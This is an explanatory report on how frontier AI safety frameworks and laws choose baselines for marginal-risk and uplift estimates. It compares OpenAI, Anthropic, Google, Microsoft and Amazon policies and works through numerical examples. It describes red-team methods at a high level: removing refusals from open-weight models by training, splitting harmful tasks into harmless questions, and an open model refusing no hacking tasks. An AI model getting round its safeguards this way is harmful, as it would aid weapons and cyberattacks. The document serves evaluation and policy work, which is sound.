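# Counterfactual baselines in frontier AI safety frameworks and laws

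## What a baseline is and how it changes a risk estimate

In AI risk assessment, a baseline is what people could do if the model being assessed did not exist. Assessors compare the model with this counterfactual. Someone planning a biological attack without the newest chatbot would still have search engines, textbooks, older chatbots and perhaps a model that anyone can download. The estimated risk of the new model depends on which of these the assessor counts, so two careful teams can test the same model and report very different risks. AI developers write such comparisons into policies called safety frameworks, and lawmakers now require some developers to publish those policies.

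### Safety frameworks and how they became public

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Two months earlier, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) had counted thirteen because it included the Shanghai AI Lab.

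Nine of METR's twelve frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. The developer starts from a threat scenario, such as a novice making a known pathogen, works out what abilities a model would need to make the scenario realistic, and tests for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level opens a new route with no ready precedent. Both definitions contain a comparison, since "increases" and "new" only have meaning relative to a prior state of the world. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

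Publishing safety frameworks became an international norm at the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which it had agreed with South Korea and sixteen companies; four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the developer adequately mitigated them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the French summit. The commitments are voluntary and specify neither a baseline nor a unit of measurement. According to AGORA's copy of the text (2024), a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment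 contexts or other factors.

Part of this promise has since become a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how signatories should define tiers of systemic risk, the term in EU law for large-scale harm from the most capable models. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its official framework under the California act and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had expanded their frameworks as the American and European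 deadlines approached, but that some still lacked quantitative thresholds.

Safety frameworks change quickly, so a quotation from one needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

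### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

Absolute risk is the total chance and size of harm involving a model, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is what remains after subtracting the risk that would exist anyway:

marginal risk = R(with model) − R(baseline)

R is the expected harm in each situation, calculated by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its size and adding the results. The difference in R can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

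Assessors favour the marginal figure partly because it is easier to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative even when both estimates are uncertain. Other industries also use comparisons. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

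What developers usually measure is narrower than risk. Uplift is how much better a person or group performs a harmful task with the model than in the baseline. It can be a difference between two success rates, or a ratio:

uplift ratio = P(success with model) / P(success in baseline)

Suppose a novice has a 12% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task with a new model, a 3% chance with internet search alone, and a 10% chance with search plus the AI models already on the market. Changing only the baseline, from search alone to search plus existing models, lowers the uplift ratio from 12/3 = 4 to 12/10 = 1.2.

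To get from uplift to marginal risk, an assessor also needs to know how many people would try and how much harm a success would cause. If *n* people make the attempt, each success causes harm *H*, and the model affects neither number, then

marginal risk = n × H × [P(success with model) − P(success in baseline)]

The ratio alone is not enough, because a fourfold increase from one in a million is a much smaller change than a fourfold increase from 3%. The two assumptions can also fail, because a model might lead people to attempt an attack who would otherwise never have tried, or make a successful attack larger. OpenAI accounts for both possibilities when it describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as lower barriers to entry or greater impact. A trial that measures only the success rate of a fixed group of volunteers detects neither effect.

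### What a complete baseline specifies

A phrase like "compared with existing tools" is too loose to produce a number. Before anyone can reproduce a comparison, the assessor has to settle the following:

- The tools available. A search engine alone is a weaker starting point than a search engine with textbooks, specialist software and AI models.
- The date. "Existing tools" without a year is a moving standard, because each new model joins the existing tools as soon as its developer releases it.
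- The actor's skill and resources. In its 2025 framework Microsoft distinguished a person with a doctorate in a related field from a medium-skilled person with, for example, a science or engineering education, and both from a low-skilled one. Advice that transforms a beginner's chances may add almost nothing for a state laboratory.
- Whether the tested model has its safeguards on. Strictly, this describes the other side of the comparison, but the result is unreadable without it. A model that refuses every dangerous request will show no uplift, and the same model may show a great deal once someone has removed or bypassed the refusals. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends reporting both figures, on the ground that either one alone can mislead, and finds that companies rarely test both versions.
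- The outcome measured. Finding information, finishing a laboratory procedure, building a weapon and causing deaths are separate steps, and a model may help with one and not the next.

The last item caused trouble early on. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., February 2024) cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. It added that information might not be the main obstacle. If so, a trial of information-gathering could reveal little about the risk of an attack, whether it found no advantage or a large one.

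A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier for CBRN if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's assistance with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This definition specifies the tools, date, actor and outcome, but not the state of the model's safeguards or a numerical threshold for "meaningful".

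Of these choices, whether the baseline includes other AI models probably changes the result most. Chen and Alaga (2025) named the two options in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the novice example, the 3% is a pre-AI baseline and the 10% is a post-AI one. The pre-AI baseline stays fixed, so uplift measured against it includes the effect of every model since. The post-AI baseline rises with each release, so uplift measured against it reflects only what the newest model adds. Chen and Alaga found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. The cutoff for a pre-AI baseline is also a little imprecise. Chen and Alaga illustrate it with the technology of 2023, when ChatGPT was already public, while OpenAI's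 cutoff is 2021.

### Origins in the debate over open models

Marginal risk entered AI policy through a debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Critics feared that criminals would use these models for bioweapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that developers could not monitor that use or withdraw a model once it was released. Defenders replied that much of the dangerous material was already on the internet. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and others urged both sides to ask how much risk open models added relative to closed models or older technologies.

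Kapoor and colleagues turned that advice into a six-step procedure. An analyst identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the defences that exist without open models; presents evidence of the additional risk; considers how easily society could defend against it; and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that these gaps made the studies insufficient as evidence that open models had increased the risk, but did not make them wrong.

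Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. For the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of the open models of early 2024 to be low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a fine-tuned open model put them within reach of people with no skill. Kapoor and colleagues also noted that an analyst could compare an open release with a hypothetical release of the same model behind a company's interface, instead of with the status quo. The analyst would then have to assess how well the company's safeguards worked.

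The US government adopted the concept of marginal risk in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open-weight models that an executive order had requested. The report covered the models' marginal risks and benefits. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, and greater than the risk from less capable AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines. The risk also had to come from future open models over and above those already in circulation, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. In the terms used later, NTIA combined pre-AI and post-AI baselines, and a risk had to exceed all of them. NTIA conceded that this was hard to show, because most research examined models that developers had already released, so the evidence for restricting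 a model might arrive only after its release. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without mandating restrictions on them.

NTIA warned that it would be unwise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems existed. Its method was meant to avoid holding open models to stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks, not to decide how much risk is acceptable.

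Developers of closed models have since applied the same reasoning to their own releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

### Reference points in use

The table gives one document for each reference point. METR quotes the Google DeepMind wording. Williams and colleagues quote OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and describe the provision in the EU Code. Entries from 2025 give that year's wording.

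| Reference point | Document | Wording or content |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines" |
| Tools of an earlier year | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | "baseline of tools available in 2021" |
| A world without generative AI | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0, September 2025 | "baseline without generative AI" |
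| Existing tools and public research | Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |
| Open-weight models already released | Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2025 | "currently available open-weights models" |
| A world without one particular model | Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | "uniquely enable" |
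| Open models, for security measures only | EU Code of Practice, Commitment 6, 2025 | Permits comparison with open models when setting security |
| A competitor's safeguards | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2, April 2025 | Another developer's model without "comparable" safeguards |
| Human experts | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | "broadly equivalent to an expert human" |
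| A fixed amount of harm | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |

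## Baselines set at internet search or at an earlier year

When assessing biological weapons risk, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the best AI models of 2023, and Amazon with public research and internet search.

### OpenAI's reference years

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas of risk. Three of the six thresholds have a dated baseline.

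| Level | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Help novices create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without a person | No stated baseline |
| Cybersecurity, High | Automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date |
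| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | No stated baseline |
| AI self-improvement, High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers' "2024 baseline" |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time | The pace of progress in 2024 |

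In the biological comparison, anything a determined novice could have found with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 does not count as help from the model. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It treats each result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since misusers may later find better ways to draw them out.

For self-improvement, OpenAI compares its researchers with their own 2024 baseline, which includes access to AI because they already had the company's models that year. At the Critical level, OpenAI compares the time needed for a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. The improvement must take a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI puts that fifth at about four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks for the original step. The faster pace must also last for several months.

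OpenAI also uses a fixed year when it decides which dangers to track. One of its five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework, is that a harm must be "net new". This means the harm could not already be caused at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and no frontier AI. Cybersecurity had to meet this criterion too, so OpenAI's decision to track it involved a comparison with 2021, even though its thresholds describe only what a model can do.

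An ability is easier to test than an advantage over an earlier year. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it, and did not need a control group to do so. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws, and in expert-led tests it used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser.

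The word "hardened" still implies some comparison, because what counts as hardened depends on how good defences are at the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's and Irregular's findings can both be right, because they tested different targets and the threshold does not define "hardened". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged version 2 of the framework clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified.

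### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI has announced changes to the framework, but version 2 still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the word "evolve" for these changes, which Axios called a rewrite. OpenAI wants the new version to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. None of these aims concerns the 2021 or 2024 baselines.

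On 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra against the Critical wording of version 2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has the same categories and the High and Critical levels. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one while the update was still in preparation.

OpenAI has also applied its self-improvement threshold. In September, it placed Astra below the score on one of its main tests that would have suggested a High rating. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the smaller step, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

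### Anthropic's reference points

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest on METR's list, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a system can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, but does not specify a baseline.

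A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, a few hundred such specialists worldwide, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A footnote gives "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means.

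Those models included GPT-4, so Anthropic's baseline includes a capable chatbot that OpenAI's does not. OpenAI limits all tools to those of 2021, whereas Anthropic's footnote limits only the AI models, so a team in Anthropic's baseline could still use laboratory equipment released after 2023.

Anthropic has another threshold for AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also meets the threshold. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend would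 lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, they make a 9-fold gain per year. At double that rate, they would make two years' gains in one year, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has changed the wording several times this year. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Anthropic meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, but the phrase could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged when it released version 3.1 in April. The two can differ considerably, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. By version 3.4, Anthropic had removed the dates.

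### Historical and counterfactual baselines

A historical baseline is the world as it was at an earlier date, while a counterfactual baseline is today's world without the model, or without any AI. The two match only if nothing else relevant has changed since that date.

In July 2026, Anthropic decided to judge its research threshold against the past pace of AI progress rather than the pace expected without AI tools. The threshold is therefore not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower still without those tools. Anthropic explained in the changelog to version 3.4 that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, there may be good reason to expect the existing trend to continue.

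The rule is easier to see with symbols. Let *a* be the actual rate of progress, *c* the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI, and *h* the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. An acceleration must satisfy both

a ≥ 2c and a ≥ 2h

The first condition uses a counterfactual baseline and the second a historical one. The hypothetical cases below set *h* at 1.

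| Case | Rate without AI's help (*c*) | Actual rate (*a*) | Compared with the counterfactual | Compared with the past | Both conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 times | 1.0 times | No |
| More chips and staff, little help from AI | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | No |
| AI drives an acceleration | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | Yes |

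Requiring both makes sense for a threshold meant to detect acceleration, but the threshold would be a poor measure of how much AI research depends on AI. In the first case, AI is responsible for more than half of all progress, yet the threshold is not met. If whatever was slowing progress then went away, the pace could double with no change in the models.

OpenAI might classify that case differently. Its High level for self-improvement is based on how much a model helps each researcher, so a model could qualify even if the overall pace of progress stayed the same. OpenAI's Critical level is closer to Anthropic's threshold, because one of that level's two tests compares the actual pace of progress with the pace in 2024.

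The same distinction applies to weapons. The change since 2021 in a novice's chance of success has two parts:

P(today, with model) − P(2021) = [P(today, with model) − P(today, without AI)] + [P(today, without AI) − P(2021)]

Suppose a novice would have had a 3% chance of success in 2021 and has a 12% chance today with a new model, and that cheaper equipment and newly published methods alone would have raised the 3% to 5%. The historical difference is 9 percentage points, of which AI accounts for 7 and everything else for 2. Isolating AI's contribution requires a counterfactual baseline, because a historical baseline measures the total increase in danger.

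OpenAI's biological threshold mixes the two, because it defines "counterfactual assistance" relative to the tools available in 2021. To keep the other 2 points out of the result, OpenAI would have to restrict the person with the model to those same tools. Google DeepMind's "baseline without generative AI", from September 2025, is more clearly counterfactual, because it removes one technology and names no year.

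It is less clear whether Amazon's baseline includes modern AI. In February 2025 the company set its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", and gave internet search as an example. The example suggests a baseline from before modern AI, but chatbots are also existing tools. Internet search itself no longer excludes AI, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

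### The case for a fixed point

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that small increases compound. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success to 1.2 times what it was with the previous model. A developer that compares each release only with its predecessor will report an uplift ratio of 1.2 every time, which may never look alarming. But a novice who started with a 3% chance would have a 7.5% chance after five releases and almost 19% after ten, which are uplift ratios of 2.5 and 6.2 over the original 3%.

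Potential victims are exposed to the total risk, whichever developer added the last part of it. Anthropic partly accepts this point, promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small because of other developers' models.

A fixed baseline also keeps safeguards in place. Once a model gives novices meaningful help compared with 2021, its equally capable successors will too, and the developer has to keep safeguards on them. If the baseline included the latest models, a developer could argue that a dangerous ability no longer counted because it had become common. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together on 17 November 2026, and EconoTimes reported that OpenAI rated both High for biological and chemical risk. If each had been the baseline for the other, at least one might have shown no uplift.

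Outsiders can also hold a developer to a date more easily than to a phrase such as "existing tools". If OpenAI changed 2021 to 2025, anyone comparing the two versions would notice.

### Objections and replies

Any particular year is somewhat arbitrary. Language models were already available in 2021, since OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers from 2020. A 2023 baseline is less precise, because GPT-4 came out that March and the best model in January was much weaker than the best in December. Defenders of fixed baselines can reply that the exact year matters only if the risk changed much between the candidate years. This is a good defence of 2021, when chatbots probably gave novices little help with weapons, and a weaker one of 2023. Governments similarly measure cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from base years such as 1990 and 2005, which stops the target from moving, although the choice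 of year affects how large a cut looks.

Different developers also use different years. If a novice's chance of success was 3% with the tools of 2021 and 4% with those of 2023, a model that raises it to 12% has an uplift ratio of 4 from the earlier year and 3 from the later one. Converting between the two ratios is simple if someone has measured the change from 2021 to 2023, but is otherwise guesswork. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds would not be equivalent even if they used the same year, because OpenAI's dated threshold is about novices and known threats, while Anthropic's is about well-funded teams and novel threats.

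The more serious difficulty is that the conditions of an earlier year become harder to reproduce. To measure an advantage over 2021, researchers need people who work without modern AI, but it is hard to find volunteers who have learned nothing from a chatbot, or to give them a search engine as it was in 2021. Historical records solve this problem only where someone took the right measurement at the time. OpenAI can still compare the pace of new models with 2024 because the release dates of o1 and o3 are on record, but a novice's chance of making a pathogen in 2021 cannot be looked up in the same way.

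OpenAI defines its self-improvement threshold by reference to how much work an OpenAI researcher got done in 2024, but none of the five self-improvement tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card measures that baseline directly. In one test, Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The other four covered code for OpenAI's own chips, the training of a small language model, the further training of existing models, and machine-learning competitions. OpenAI allows for this gap by treating such tests as proxies and basing the final decision on judgement as well as scores.

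Counterfactual baselines are no easier to reconstruct. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would progress without AI's help, which it cannot observe now that its researchers use AI. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of its research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In July it acknowledged in the changelog that the current threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A historical baseline is easier to reconstruct if the records exist.

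The remaining objection is that a fixed baseline is little help in deciding whether to release the next model. That decision requires knowing what would change if the model stayed unreleased. Once a company's models have passed the High level, however, a slightly better model and a much better one receive the same rating unless one of them reaches Critical.

Much of this objection is about reporting ratings instead of numbers. If a novice's chance of success was 3% in 2021, and is 10% with an old model and 12% with a new one, the differences from the 2021 figure are 7 and 9 percentage points. Subtracting 7 from 9 gives the new model's contribution of 2 points, but someone who knows only the 2 points cannot work out the 9. A developer that published measurements from a fixed baseline would therefore give readers both figures, as long as it tested the old and new models in the same way.

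That calculation requires the old model to be the best alternative available to an attacker. The best alternative may be another company's model, or one that anyone can download, and the developer may never have tested it against the tools of 2021. If such a model already gives novices a 12% chance, withholding the new model would not lower their chances, even though the new model still shows a fourfold uplift over the fixed baseline.

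## Baselines that include existing and open-weight models

Supporters of a post-AI baseline judge a release by what it adds to a world that already has public chatbots and downloadable open-weight models, because those models exist whether or not the developer releases its own. Microsoft and Google both allow this comparison in their 2026 frameworks, and OpenAI used it in August 2025 when it released its own open-weight models.

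### Microsoft's and Google's provisions

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards before deployment. The rating comes mainly from capability tests, but Microsoft may adjust it after a "holistic risk assessment" that considers the model's uplift "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models".

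The quoted phrase is unchanged from the February 2025 version, but the comparison now looks more optional. In 2025, Microsoft wrote that test results and outside factors "then inform" the rating; the new wording is "may also inform". Microsoft does not specify how far the comparison can move a rating. Its CBRN thresholds refer to "meaningful uplift" without a baseline, so on that wording alone, a model that greatly helped a science graduate make a known weapon would be high-risk. But if a downloadable model already gave the same help, Microsoft's assessors could arguably choose a lower rating.

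Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses different baselines for different decisions. Version 3.1, from 17 April, is the latest on Google DeepMind's list. Google still compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether it has reached a misuse threshold. If it has, Google also considers what is already available when deciding what to do about the model.

Each threshold comes with a recommended level of security against theft of the model's weights. Google may adjust the level if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". It reasons that higher security would then have limited benefit, presumably because a thief could get an equally capable model with less effort.

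Google applies similar reasoning to releases. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the marginal risk of its own release likely to be low. One of its examples specifies a non-Google model. Without such a limit, a company could justify each new model by pointing to its last one. Microsoft's wording does not limit the comparison to other companies' models.

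Google does not list the comparison among its factors for releasing models that could greatly accelerate AI research or undermine human control. It does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that an attacker may need only one capable model, so a second adds little risk, whereas each model that might escape control adds a separate chance of disaster. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and adding a second such model could double that probability.

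### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied this baseline to its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Because it could do little about misuse after releasing the weights, it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much harm the models might add to what existing technology already made possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. Testing only the released version would have missed this danger, because attackers can train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests.

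The OpenAI team imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, with little effect on its general abilities. The team then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on hacking competitions with a command line. OpenAI did not release either version.

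For biology, the team compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level. The team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by tricking a closed model or splitting a harmful task into harmless questions. The table gives the results for gpt-oss after the extra training.

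| Biology test | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge of laboratory work | Similar to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better | Worse |
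| Four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | Similar |

Without the extra training or a browser, gpt-oss had a smaller advantage, and another open model scored about as well or better on most tests. In cybersecurity, the only comparison was with o3, a closed model, and every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The evidence that gpt-oss added little to existing open models therefore comes only from biology.

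Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, since their training sets were small and their tools basic. Some margins of error were several points wide, as large as some of the differences. New open models also changed the baseline during the study, and two of them, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for the SecureBio tests.

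According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after the extra training. OpenAI separately considered whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and cited the similar scores of existing open models as evidence that it would not. Both findings supported release, so the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if gpt-oss-120b and its open rivals had all reached High. In that situation, the choice of baseline could have determined whether OpenAI released the model.

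### How far open models trail the frontier

The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026 on its index of overall ability. That gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a lag of a few months can still be noticeable.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the two 2026 estimates do not show that the gap has widened again.

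Estimates of how far open models lag can differ by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks but four to six on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. If so, estimates from public benchmarks make the open-weight baseline look stronger than it is.

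But open models also tend to have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. An attacker might get more help from such a model than from a stronger one that usually refuses. The stronger model would then provide no uplift over a baseline that includes the open model.

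In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had made it pointless to debate restrictions on Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. AISI's estimate the following month suggests that this went a little too far, because if attackers have to wait at least four months for an equivalent open model, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws.

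### The case for using the world as it stands

The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that it estimates the causal effect of the decision the developer is actually making:

effect of release = R(today's world with the model) − R(today's world without it)

In the earlier example, a novice has a 3% chance of success using internet search alone, 10% with search and existing models, and 12% with a new model. Of 100 such novices who try, about 12 will succeed if the developer releases the model and about 10 if it does not, so the release adds about two successes. Comparing the new model with search alone would attribute about nine successes to the release, but about seven of those would happen anyway because existing models are already available.

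This matters because withholding a model deprives security teams of a tool for finding flaws and researchers of an assistant. A developer that weighed those losses against nine prevented attacks would overestimate the benefit of withholding the model. For similar reasons, medical researchers often compare a new drug with the best existing treatment when deciding whether doctors should switch.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms instead of as a ratio. The paper leaves open whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company's own models count or only its competitors'.

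A causal estimate also depends on what attackers would do without the new model. An existing model is a full substitute only if attackers know about it, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing by using it alongside the new one. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions hold in practice. Attackers may use a famous model because they have never heard of a more dangerous one, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

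Timing also complicates the estimate. If an equally capable open model will appear in three months anyway, a release today mostly brings the danger forward. Subtracting the later risk as well would be consistent, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

### How small increases add up

The main objection to post-AI baselines, which Chen and Alaga make in their 2025 paper, is that each new model might appear to add little risk while the cumulative risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. Chen and Alaga found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and they examined what could happen if developers shifted towards post-AI ones.

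They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Google already states the baseline for its misuse thresholds in a footnote, while Microsoft doesn't specify the baseline for "meaningful uplift". The last recommendation is the most demanding because no developer controls the total risk.

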